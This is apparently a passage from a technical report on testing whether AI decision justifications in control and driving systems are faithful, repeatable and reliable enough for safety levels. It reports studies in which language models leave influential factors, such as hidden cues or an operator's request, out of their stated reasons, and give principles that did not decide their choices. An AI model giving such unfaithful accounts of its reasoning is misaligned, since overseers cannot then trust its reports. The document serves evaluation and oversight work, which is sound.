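All four tests start from a recorded decision and its justification. Engineers leave the justification unchanged, change the input to the component that made the decision, and run that component again.

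1. Change a factor that the justification cites. The decision should often change.
2. Change a factor that it doesn't cite. The decision should stay the same.
3. Remove the cited evidence, and in a separate run remove everything else. The decision should change when the cited evidence is missing and survive when only that evidence is left.
4. Ask an observer to predict decisions on altered inputs, with and without the justification. The justification should make the predictions more accurate.

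Let F be the share of reruns in which the decision differs from the original after a factor is changed, and F₀ the share when the input is unchanged. The influence score, F − F₀, should be high for cited factors and near zero for uncited ones.

Pawar, Ramanayake and Kemal (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, scored the factors that language models cited when they gave advice or monitored prompts inside agent workflows. A factor's necessity was how often changing it changed the output. Its sufficiency was how often the output stayed the same when the factor was kept and other changeable information was removed. In 57.6% of the advisors' responses, at least one uncited factor had a higher necessity score than the weakest cited one, and in 58.1% the same was true of sufficiency. For prompt monitoring, the rates were 25.8% for necessity and 8.9% for sufficiency. The cited factors carried useful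 information, but they often weren't the most influential.

Removing evidence needs a different control, because any deletion shortens the input and may make it unusual. The score is therefore the share of decisions that change after engineers remove the cited evidence, minus the share that change after they remove the same amount of randomly chosen evidence. *SAE-Audit* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind on 250 clinical-trial protocols, with random passages matched to the cited ones in number and length. Deleting the passages that two language models cited moved their predictions in the expected direction in 68 to 74% of cases. The figure was 76 to 79% for a simpler model whose reasons came directly from its own arithmetic. The language models also gave quotations that did not exist in the protocol 16 to 19% of the time, and deletion cannot test those.

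A removal test can also examine the justification a model gives after a fact is removed. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) built a system that sorts money-laundering alerts. They remove an important fact, such as a link to a high-risk account, and check that the decision changes as expected and that the new rationale no longer cites the missing fact. The system scored 0.76 on this measure, using synthetic data. The designers define the expected change, so a failure could mean that the explanation is unfaithful or only that the model disagrees with the designers.

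The prediction test has a standard formula. If the observer is right in a share a₀ of cases without the justification and a₁ with it, then

normalised gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀).

If an observer predicts 70 of 100 handover decisions correctly without the justifications and 82 after reading them, the gain is 12 out of a possible 30, or 40%. A negative result means the justifications mislead the observer.

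### Paired runs and random variation

Language models can decide differently on identical inputs, so a changed decision proves little by itself. In a hypothetical example, a model can exclude a camera after weighing a maintenance note, the weather and an operator's request. Engineers collect 50 situations in which it excluded the camera and cited the maintenance note, then rerun each one five times.

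| Input in the rerun | Decisions that changed (of 50) | Share | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5 | 10% | – |
| Note reworded, same meaning | 6 | 12% | 2 points |
| Note reports a sound camera (cited) | 34 | 68% | 58 points |
| Rain changed to clear weather (uncited) | 7 | 14% | 4 points |
| Operator's request reversed (uncited) | 24 | 48% | 38 points |

The maintenance note clearly influenced the decision, and the effect came from its meaning, since rewording it made little difference. The 4-point difference for the weather could easily be chance, because its standard error with 50 pairs is about 6.5 points. Without the unchanged reruns, an engineer might have read the 14% as evidence that the weather mattered.

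The main problem is that the operator's request influenced many decisions, but the justification never mentioned it. A reader would believe that the model acted only on the camera's condition, when it was also following the operator's request. Checking it against the log would not reveal this omission unless engineers had already listed the request as a fact the justification must mention.

One number can summarise many such tests. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) records for each factor whether it influenced the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it, then correlates the two. For example, suppose engineers test 200 factors:

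| | Influential | Not influential |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | 60 | 20 |
| Not mentioned | 30 | 90 |

The correlation is (60 × 90 − 20 × 30) / √(80 × 120 × 90 × 110) = 0.49, where 1 would mean that the model mentioned exactly the influential factors. A model can't raise this score by mentioning everything, because the correlation is undefined if mention never varies. The published version counts a factor as influential if it changes even one decision. If the model's decisions vary from run to run, it would be safer to require that the factor change decisions clearly more often than repeat runs do.

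### When two reasons are each enough

ENWAR 3.0 hands over to a second station if that station is stronger by at least a set margin, or if the first path is blocked and the second station is stronger by any amount. Both conditions can hold at once. Suppose the margin is 3 decibels, the second station is 4 decibels stronger, a bus blocks the first path, and the report gives only the bus as the reason.

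Removing either condition leaves the other in place, so the system still hands over. An engineer who clears only the blockage will therefore wrongly conclude that it didn't matter. Arunkumar makes the general point that when reasons are independent, each factor appears unnecessary.

Varying the two conditions together solves the problem. The table compares the published rule with two hypothetical components, one that uses only the margin and one that uses only the blockage.

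| First path blocked? | Second station's advantage | Published rule | Margin only | Blockage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4 dB | Hand over | Hand over | Hand over |
| No | 4 dB | Hand over | Hand over | Stay |
| Yes | 1 dB | Hand over | Stay | Hand over |
| No | 1 dB | Stay | Stay | Stay |

Clearing the blockage alone can't distinguish the published rule from a margin-only component, which ignores blockages, because both still hand over. The third row distinguishes them because, with the path blocked and the advantage cut to 1 decibel, the published rule still hands over but the margin-only component stays. If the deciding component behaves like the published rule in all four rows, the report about the bus gives a real but incomplete reason.

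According to Arunkumar's analysis, a set of changes can reverse a decision only if it breaks every sufficient reason for that decision. Here the reasons are "margin met" and "path blocked and second station stronger". Unblocking the path and making the second station's advantage too small to meet the margin breaks both. So does making the second station weaker than the first, because the margin is then no longer met and the second station is no longer stronger. A test that makes the second station weaker would show that power matters, while a test that only lowers its advantage from 4 decibels to 1 would show that it doesn't. Engineers should therefore record both which factor they changed and by how much.

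Overlapping reasons can be very common. In Arunkumar's version of the US food-assistance rules, 2,176 of the 3,108 feature combinations that lead to a denial include at least two reasons for it. These are possible combinations rather than actual applicants, so the share among real denials may differ.

Testing every set of factors quickly becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, and each needs repeat runs if a language model makes the decision. Changing the factors one at a time and in pairs takes 55 altered inputs (10 single changes and 45 pairs), which is enough to find two overlapping reasons as long as one change can break each of them. Three independent reasons would require changing three factors at once. If engineers know the rule, they can work out which sets to change without searching.

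### Do models' explanations help predict their behaviour?

The founding studies date from 2023. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues found models used hidden cues to answer questions but left those cues out of their stated reasoning. Lanham and colleagues introduced measures of whether the reasoning affected the answer, such as how the answer changes when a model must give it before finishing its reasoning. A hidden-cue test works only if the cue influences the model's answer. Stronger models are less and less influenced by such cues, so newer studies look for other measures.

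The most favourable recent evidence comes from the prediction test. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models for yes-or-no judgements and explanations on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five other models then tried to predict each model's judgement on a similar case, with and without the explanation. The 7,000 pairs of cases came mostly from real data, and the cases in each pair differed in at most two features.

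The explanations raised the observers' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11 to 37% of the possible improvement. Part of the shortfall came from random variation in the models being explained, which observers could not have predicted from any explanation. For Qwen3-32B, the measured gain was 35.6% of the possible improvement, and repeat runs indicated that at most 77.8% was achievable, so random variation accounts for only about a third of the gap between the measured gain and 100%.

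Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions. But the replacements still achieved 88 to 95% of the gain. Most of the benefit apparently came from a sensible account of the task, which an outsider could have written, rather than from the deciding model's knowledge of itself. Similarly, an observer with a good account of radio handovers can predict a roadside station's behaviour fairly well, even if whoever wrote the account never saw the station's software.

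Some explanations were badly misleading. In about 6 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women switched places, it chose to swerve, so the stated principle had not decided the case, even though it sounded reasonable.

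The gain also varied widely by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not provide enough assurance for safety-critical systems. The method transfers to a control system more easily than the results do, because none of the datasets involved sensors or deadlines.

### Larger models and more convincing prompts

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model labelled a text, for example as a positive or negative film review, made the smallest edit it expected to change its label, and then labelled the edited text. If the label changed, the model had correctly identified something its decision depended on.

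The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Going from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters takes roughly 4.5 doublings, which would add about 54 points. ENWAR 3.0's 3B model and its best 70B model differed by only about 2 points in reasoning correctness. If Kalyvas and colleagues' result also holds for these models, which nobody has tested, their reports could score almost the same but differ greatly in faithfulness.

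The improvement with model size probably levels off. In Mayne and colleagues' tests of the Qwen family, the share of highly misleading explanations fell from 15.1% for a 0.6B model to 7.4% for a 32B one, and the gain from explanations rose steadily with size. They found no clear relationship with size among the proprietary models they tested.

A prompt can make a model's explanations look better while making them less faithful. In one condition, Kalyvas and colleagues had the model name the main evidence for its label before editing the text. Its edits became smaller and fell more often on the words that people had marked as evidence, but they changed the model's own label less often. The prompt had pushed the model towards evidence that people find convincing, even where its decision depended on something else.

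ENWAR 3.0's priming carries a similar risk. Its scoring doesn't measure whether the stated reason influenced the choice, so scores could rise while faithfulness stays the same or falls. A builder could check for this by running the influence tests on the same recorded situations before and after priming.

### The case against these tests

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing faithfulness tests don't suit language models' explanations of themselves. The usual tests alter an input and watch the output, and they depend on three assumptions:

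- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. Language models can give different answers and explanations on identical inputs, so even one model may not match itself.
- Similar inputs lead to similar decisions if the reasoning is similar. But a changed comma or capital letter can alter a model's answer.
- Each part of the input contributes independently. In practice, a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, and text with words removed can look so unnatural that the model refuses to answer.

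Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that a model can report on its own processing, because it generates the explanation in the same way as any other text. Asking for an explanation can change the decision, so a faithful test would have to separate the decision from the request for an explanation.

Better experiments can deal with much of this. Rerunning the model on an unchanged input measures random variation, rewording the input measures sensitivity to phrasing, and varying factors in sets reveals reasons that overlap. Unnatural inputs are less of a problem in a control system than in an essay, because the inputs are mostly fields with a known range. A record with "blocked" changed from yes to no looks like any other, but it can still describe an impossible situation. If engineers change that field and leave the received power at its blocked level, a good model may react to the contradiction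 instead. Engineers therefore have to change related fields together, and using recorded situations that differ naturally is safer still.

When a model answers from its training, this complicates the experiment but is also a finding. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that if an explanation credits certain facts and the decision stays the same when they are removed, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. The exception to check for is the two-reasons problem, where the stated reason was real but a second reason was enough to keep the decision the same.

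Their doubt about models' self-knowledge is harder to settle. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for models' own explanations, which suggests that models have some self-knowledge. This finding doesn't support ENWAR 3.0's reports on agent versions, because the choice comes from a separate network that the language model cannot inspect. ENWAR 3.0 separates the decision from the explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend for a test, but this separation also prevents the language model from seeing how the decision was made.

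### Stated and executed actions in driving models

Editing ENWAR 3.0's report can't change the decision it describes, because that decision has already taken effect. But some driving models write their reasoning before they produce a path for the car, so researchers can edit the reasoning and measure how far the path moves.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this on four models. They deleted the reasoning or rewrote its decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the path moved, subtracting the effect of a harmless paraphrase. For scale, they compared each result with the movement caused by blanking the cameras. They also checked how often a model's path went to the side its reasoning stated when nothing was edited. The table covers the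 three models with enough stated turns to judge. The percentages in the middle columns are calculated from the published distances.

| Model and dataset | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of rewriting the decision | Path followed the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 8% | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 (49%) |
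| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 19% | 71 of 155 (46%) |

How often a model's path matches its stated decision does not show how much the decision influences the path. AutoVLA's path nearly always matched its stated side, yet rewriting the decision moved the path less than deleting the text did. AutoVLA probably works out both the text and the path from the same images, so they agree without one causing the other. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to a rewritten decision, but its own stated side predicted its path no better than chance. An auditor who checked only agreement would have concluded that AutoVLA's reasoning caused its driving.

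*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even weaker influence. When researchers inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration into the same scene, the paths stayed nearly identical as long as the model had either the camera images or the car's recent motion. For Alpamayo-1.5, the inserted text had no measurable effect in any configuration, which conflicts with the 19% in the table. The two studies used different edits and measures, but both found that the camera images matter much more than the text.

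In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on unusual situations such as road closures, accidents and night driving. Their software extracted four steering and acceleration actions from each model's reasoning and compared them with the planned path. At least one of the four actions did not match the path in 50 to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model. Requiring all four to match is a strict standard, and on average 50 to 77% of the individual actions did match. Removing the reasoning from four of the driving models changed their scores by no more than 0.16 on a 10-point scale.

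Wagner and colleagues had a simple motion model carry out the actions named in the reasoning instead of the models' own plans. Driving scores improved for eight of the ten models, by up to 1.34 points, but fell by almost 0.4 points for the two strongest planners, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2. These tests compared planned paths with recorded reference paths, so other road users could not react to the car.

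*Commit2Drive* (2026) describes training methods that reward agreement between text and action, and monitors that flag or reject a mismatch while the system runs. A more direct approach is to carry out the stated action, which largely removes the mismatch by design. ENWAR 3.0 already works this way, since ordinary software runs the agent versions named in its structured request. The tests above are still needed to check whether the stated reasons influenced the choice.

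## Measuring repeatability and deciding how much testing is enough

Influence tests subtract the share of decisions that change even when the input stays the same. That share also matters for safety, because a system that handles an emergency correctly in one run may mishandle it in the next. After measuring it, a builder still has to decide how many test runs without a failure justify relying on the system.

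### Four tests of repeatability

A builder can repeat an input exactly, reword it without changing the facts, change a detail that should not matter, or rerun the whole test after a model update. The table lists suggestions for what should agree in each case.

| Test | Action | Agents called | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same input repeated | Must be identical | Must be identical | Must cite the same facts, but the wording may vary |
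| Same facts reworded | Must be identical | Must be identical | Must cite the same facts |
| Small change that should not matter | Must be identical, except close to a threshold | May differ if both choices are suitable and on time | Must cite the same facts, with updated values |
| Same test after a model update | Must keep every required safety action, and people review other changes | May differ if the system still meets its deadline | May differ, but must pass the record and influence checks again |

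The exception for thresholds is necessary because a small change can rightly alter a decision. If the handover margin is 0.5 decibels, a station should switch at an advantage of 0.51 and stay at 0.49. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) recommends fixing the range of harmless changes and the acceptable failure rate before testing begins. For ENWAR 3.0, harmless changes might include reordering the input fields, changing the time format, and adding GPS jitter within the receiver's normal error.

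Repeating an identical input measures the model's own randomness. The small-change test is closer to what a roadside station will encounter, because inputs on a real road almost never recur exactly.

The comparison should use logs written by ordinary software and include the time taken. Rinderle-Ma, Mangler and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Orchestration and Orchestration of Agents* that language models' reasoning times were unpredictable in a simulated lighting controller, and they advise against relying on agents to keep the log.

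### Why low temperature does not guarantee identical output

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting, T, controls how strongly the model favours the most likely tokens by raising the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/T.

Suppose a model is choosing between two agent names whose probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 60% and 40%, a ratio of 1.5. At 0.5, the setting that Nazar and colleagues chose for ENWAR 3.0, the ratio becomes 1.5² = 2.25, so the model picks the likelier name 69% of the time and two runs would differ 43% of the time. At 0.1, the setting in Dang and Gao's in-car system, it picks the likelier name 98% of the time. Lowering the temperature helps much less when the names are almost equally likely. If the probabilities start at 51% and 49%, a temperature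 of 0.1 only moves them to about 60% and 40%.

A model's output can vary even at a temperature of zero, where it always takes the most likely token. Computers round intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit of the sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server hosting a model processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the calculations. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that choice.

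Engineers can remove this source of variation, but doing so slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 61.5% for an earlier implementation. If ENWAR 3.0's slowest request took 34% longer, it would use 299 of the 300 milliseconds and leave almost no time for the beam agent. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another method that enforces identical output only for the requests that need it. A roadside computer could also avoid most of the problem by processing one request at a time, as long as background reports do not share a batch with control requests.

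Identical output makes faults easier to reproduce, but the decision can still be wrong, and the model may answer differently when someone rewords the input.

### What Dang and Gao's repeat test found

Dang and Gao ran 30 scenarios three times each with the same wording. They converted the actions to standard names before comparing them, so differences in phrasing did not count. In 27 scenarios (90.0%), all three runs produced exactly the same set of actions. The 95% confidence interval is 73.5% to 97.9%, so up to about a quarter of similar scenarios could be unstable.

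The risk level and the agents called were the same across runs in all 30 scenarios. A test that compared only the agents would have missed all three unstable cases. One involved an action unrelated to safety. In another, the directions to a safe stop varied, but every run included all the mandatory actions. In the third, a safe stop was mandatory, and only one of the three runs met all the safety requirements.

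The average overlap between runs was 0.983, where overlap is the number of actions two runs share divided by the number of distinct actions across both. This average can stay high despite a serious fault. For example, in one of the 30 scenarios, the right response to an exhausted driver might be a warning, a recommendation to rest and directions to a safe stop. If two of three runs omitted the safe stop, the overlap would be 2/3 for the two pairs that differ and 1 for the pair that agrees, or 0.78 on average. If the other 29 scenarios were perfectly stable, the overall average would still be 0.993.

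Three runs are also often too few to reveal instability. If a scenario ends differently in 10% of runs, there is a 73% chance (0.9³ + 0.1³) that all three runs will match. A builder needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the deviation at least once.

Dang and Gao could not test the effect of a model update, because the provider identified the model only as "qwen-plus", without a version number. They advise treating any new model or provider as a new system and repeating the tests. A builder using a hosted model may not know that it has been updated. One precaution is to send the model the same inputs every day and check whether the outputs shift. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) mentions a method of this kind, which compares outputs to detect whether a provider has substituted a cheaper or less precise version.

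If both versions are available, they should run on the same situations. Suppose that on 300 situations, the new version fails on 10 that the old one handled, and handles 2 on which the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the new version is probably worse. Regardless, people should examine each of the 10 new failures, since one lost safety action may be reason enough to keep the old version.

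### Three wordings are not three independent tests

Dang and Gao's main test used three wordings for each of 150 scenarios, and the full system passed 360 of the 450 inputs. It passed all three wordings in 118 scenarios, which account for 354 of those passes. The other six passes came from the remaining 32 scenarios, so the system failed every wording in between 26 and 29 scenarios.

If each wording had been an independent test with an 80% pass rate, about 77 scenarios would have passed all three (0.8³ × 150), and only one or so would have failed all three. In fact, the wordings of a scenario almost always passed or failed together. The usual formula for the effective number of independent tests is

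effective n = total inputs / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of wordings and ρ is the correlation between them. Here ρ is between 0.92 and 0.96, so the 450 inputs are worth about 155 independent ones. The margin of error on the 80% is then about 6 percentage points, not the 4 points that 450 independent tests would give. Dang and Gao avoid this mistake by comparing whole scenarios.

The same figures show a good result on the rewording test. At most six scenarios changed from pass to fail with the wording, compared with 8 to 16 for the multi-agent version without a validator and fallback. However, the test changed only the driver's or passenger's words. The fields for fatigue, battery level and faults were identical in all three versions, so the validator applied its rules to the same facts each time.

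### The answer key limits the result

Dang and Gao's two experts at first listed exactly the same required actions in only 101 of the 150 scenarios (67.3%). Most of the differences were small, since the average overlap between their lists was 0.912. They agreed completely on which actions to forbid.

For the other 49 scenarios, the answer key depends partly on how the experts settled their differences. A system that reproduced one expert's lists perfectly would not exactly match the other's in a third of cases. That figure is not directly comparable with the 80% pass rate, which did not count harmless extra actions as failures. A builder can still measure how much the key matters by scoring the system against each expert's original lists and reporting both results. If the ranking of two systems depends on which expert's lists are used, the test does not show which system is better.

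Errors in the reference answers matter more as the target failure rate falls. If 1% of the answers are wrong, nobody can use them to show that a system fails less than 0.1% of the time.

### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) discarded 24 of the 50 airline tasks in one of their benchmarks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. On the remaining tasks, the models' accuracy was higher and their confidence matched their results better. The faulty answer key could make a model look overconfident when it was confident and right.

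Their study measures reliability with 12 metrics separate from accuracy. They cover consistency between runs, robustness to faults and rewording, how well a model predicts when it is likely to fail, and the frequency and severity of rule violations. Fifteen models each attempted every task five times on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing and files, and τ-bench simulates customer service, with refunds and booking changes.

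If a model succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy. With only five runs, the scores also tend to be somewhat too high, because a model that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

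Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with a moderate rise on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model, even though Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Across runs, the models tended to choose similar types of action but in a different order. They handled injected tool faults well, but many did worse when the instructions were rephrased.

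Recent models' stated confidence matches their success rate more closely, and they break fewer rules. Their ability to tell successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and later ones may be more consistent. Each benchmark used a single software setup around the model, and neither involved sensors or a control cycle, so the method is easier to transfer than the scores. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe, much as the average overlap hid the missing safe stop.

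Another way to avoid a misleading average is to report how often all repeats succeed, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends. A system that succeeds in 90% of independent runs succeeds five times in a row only 59% of the time.

### What a clean test record establishes

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n trials without a failure. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record can't rule out with 95% confidence:

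p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the formula to ten trials with no failures and shows that the true failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%. ENWAR 3.0 makes 12,000 decisions an hour, so even a low failure rate could produce many failures.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures per hour at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 3,110 |
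| 50 | 5.8% | 700 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 120 |
| 750 | 0.40% | 48 |
| 36,000 | 0.008% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. ENWAR 3.0's reasoning test had 750 prompts, so even a perfect result would have been consistent with up to about 48 failures an hour. Each sensor combination had only 50 prompts, so a perfect result on one would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8%.

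The formula is reliable only if the builder fixes the number of trials in advance. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 299 trials. If the builder makes an ineffective repair after each failure and starts again, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%. The builder can plan from the start to allow one failure, but then needs 473 trials to support the same 1% limit.

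The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. If a bus blocks a radio link for six seconds, the resulting 20 cycles are nearly the same situation and should count as one trial. Field data cluster too. Pan and colleagues reanalysed reports of self-driving test cars leaving autonomous mode in California. The monthly counts for one company, Pony AI, had about three times the variance that independent events would produce, which makes the standard errors 1.7 times as large.

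### From test runs to safety levels

The relevant measure for a control system is usually dangerous failures per hour. Showing with 95% confidence that this rate is below one per 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years. At 12,000 decisions an hour, the system would make 3.6 billion decisions in that time.

This rate is the upper limit of the lowest band in IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control and protection systems. The standard grades safety functions from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. It limits dangerous failures per hour for functions that act continuously, and per demand for protection functions that rarely have to act. The 61508 Association's *10B SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) lists the per-demand bands. The table adds the failure-free testing needed to show that a function is below each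 band's upper limit.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours needed | Failures per demand | Clean demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |

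Only dangerous failures count towards these limits. Most wrong beams just slow a connection, so ENWAR 3.0 would need a safety level only if a vehicle depended on the link to avoid harm. A safety level also requires evidence about how engineers designed and developed the system, and failure-free hours can't replace that evidence.

A hundred stations running at once would collect 300,000 hours in 125 days. But if they are all in a dry city, none of those hours test the system in snow. A model update during those 125 days also weakens the evidence, because the earlier hours come from a different system. After any change, including one to a prompt or tool, Pan and colleagues advise retesting every part it affects.

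According to IEC (2026), voting on a third edition of the standard closed on 13 November 2026, and the new scope clarifies how the standard treats artificial intelligence. The draft sorts AI software into three classes, broadly by how well engineers can verify it with known methods. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the draft covers class I, and class II with additional requirements from a separate document. For class III, it covers only the hardware. A large language model would probably fall into class III, which is a practical reason to keep any certified safety function outside the model.

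### What protection, simulation and staged deployment can add

Independent protection reduces the harm from failures without making them rarer. *R-BED* (2026) illustrates this with a fictional agent that fails in 4% of sessions. Without protection, 80% of the failures cause harm, with an average loss of 60, so the expected loss per session is 0.04 × 0.80 × 60 = 1.92. An independent limit check leaves the failure rate at 4% but reduces the share of failures that cause harm to 1%. Those failures are more serious, with an average loss of 70, but the expected loss per session falls to 0.028.

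Adding an independent protective check can also make a strict target testable. Suppose the orchestrator makes a dangerous request at most once in 10,000 hours, and the check misses at most one in ten of those requests. Then at most one dangerous request gets through in 100,000 hours. If each claim has 97.5% confidence, both hold with at least 95% confidence. Reaching that confidence takes about 36,900 hours of operation without a dangerous request from the orchestrator, and 36 tests of the check without a miss. Ten stations could collect those hours in about five months.

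The multiplication is valid only if the one-in-ten figure still holds when the orchestrator has failed. If a camera fault causes half of the dangerous requests and also keeps the check from detecting them, the check can stop no more than half of all dangerous requests. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying reliabilities without evidence that the failures are independent, and cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. The 36 demands should therefore reproduce the orchestrator's real failures, including those whose cause also affects the check.

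Simulation can produce rare situations on request. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a sample-size formula for cases drawn at random from the expected operating conditions. Its simplified form is n = z²p/d², where n is the number of cases, p is the expected failure rate, d is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To support a failure-rate limit of 0.1% when the true rate is about 0.05%, with a margin of 0.025 percentage points, a builder needs about 31,000 cases.

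A builder can also test difficult conditions more heavily and then weight the results by how often those conditions occur. If 3,000 trials in fog without a failure show that the failure rate there is at most 0.1%, and fog is present 1% of the time, fog adds at most 0.001 percentage points to the overall rate. The reliability of this result depends on how closely the simulated fog matches real fog. Simulation doesn't make the language model faster, either. ENWAR 3.0's model needs up to three-quarters of each cycle for its request, so simulating 34 years on one processor at that speed would take about 25 years.

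Staged deployment exposes the system to conditions the designers didn't anticipate. A station could begin in shadow mode, in which the language model makes decisions but ordinary code controls the link. The model could then take control at one site with a fallback, and later at more. Results from one stage do not fully carry over to the next. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that a failure rate measured while people review each action differs from the rate without review. It also warns that a small failure rate per action adds up. At 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. Staged deployment limits how many people a failure can affect, but the system must run for a very long time before the results can show that its failure rate is very low.

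None of these counts covers kinds of failure that have not yet occurred. The chance that the next run reveals a new kind can be roughly estimated as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. With 4 such kinds in 2,000 runs, the estimate is 0.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a stricter method, which gives an upper limit on this chance that stays valid no matter when the tester stops. The basic form of the method requires independent inputs from the same conditions as real use.

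### An example test plan

The plan below illustrates how to test a system like ENWAR 3.0, assuming that a vehicle depends on the link for safety. In every row, a single dangerous failure ends the test. The builder then repairs the system and starts again with new situations, keeping a public count of the attempts. If the test ends early for any other reason, the result is "unresolved", a category that *R-BED* uses for claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. Faults in sensors, agents and the model need their own tests.

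| Measure | Sample | Condition for stopping and accepting | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same input repeated | 299 independent situations, 10 runs each | Every run contains all required safety actions | At most 1% of situations lose a safety action within 10 runs |
| Same facts reworded | 299 situations, 3 wordings each | The safety actions match in all wordings | At most 1% of situations are sensitive to these wordings |
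| Small changes that should not matter | 299 situations, 5 changes from a list fixed in advance | The safety actions match, except in cases marked beforehand as close to a threshold | At most 1% of situations are sensitive to these changes |
| Model update | 299 new situations, old and new versions | The new version loses no safety action, and people have reviewed all other changes | At most 1% of situations lose a safety action through the update |
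| Independent check | 36 dangerous requests based on real failures | The check blocks all of them | It misses at most 1 in 10 (97.5% confidence) |
| Supervised operation | 36,900 station-hours on one software version | The orchestrator makes no dangerous request | At most 1 dangerous request in 10,000 hours (97.5% confidence) |
| New kinds of failure | Random situations, with no fixed number | The upper limit on the chance of an unseen dangerous kind falls below 0.1% | At most a 0.1% chance per run of a new dangerous kind |

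## What operators and regulators need from the justifications

Testing can show how often a system fails, but someone still has to decide whether to allow a particular action, or find out why one went wrong. The information that person needs from a justification depends on when they read it and what they can still change.

| Reader | When | What the reader can still change | What the justification must supply |
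|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approving a plan | Before the action | The action itself | The exact change, its target, its limits and the evidence for it |
| Operator supervising the system | During operation | Later actions, by pausing the system or taking over | What has changed, which data are old and where agents disagree |
| Investigator or regulator | After an incident | The rules, the software and the permission to operate | What information the system had when it acted, and what people saw |

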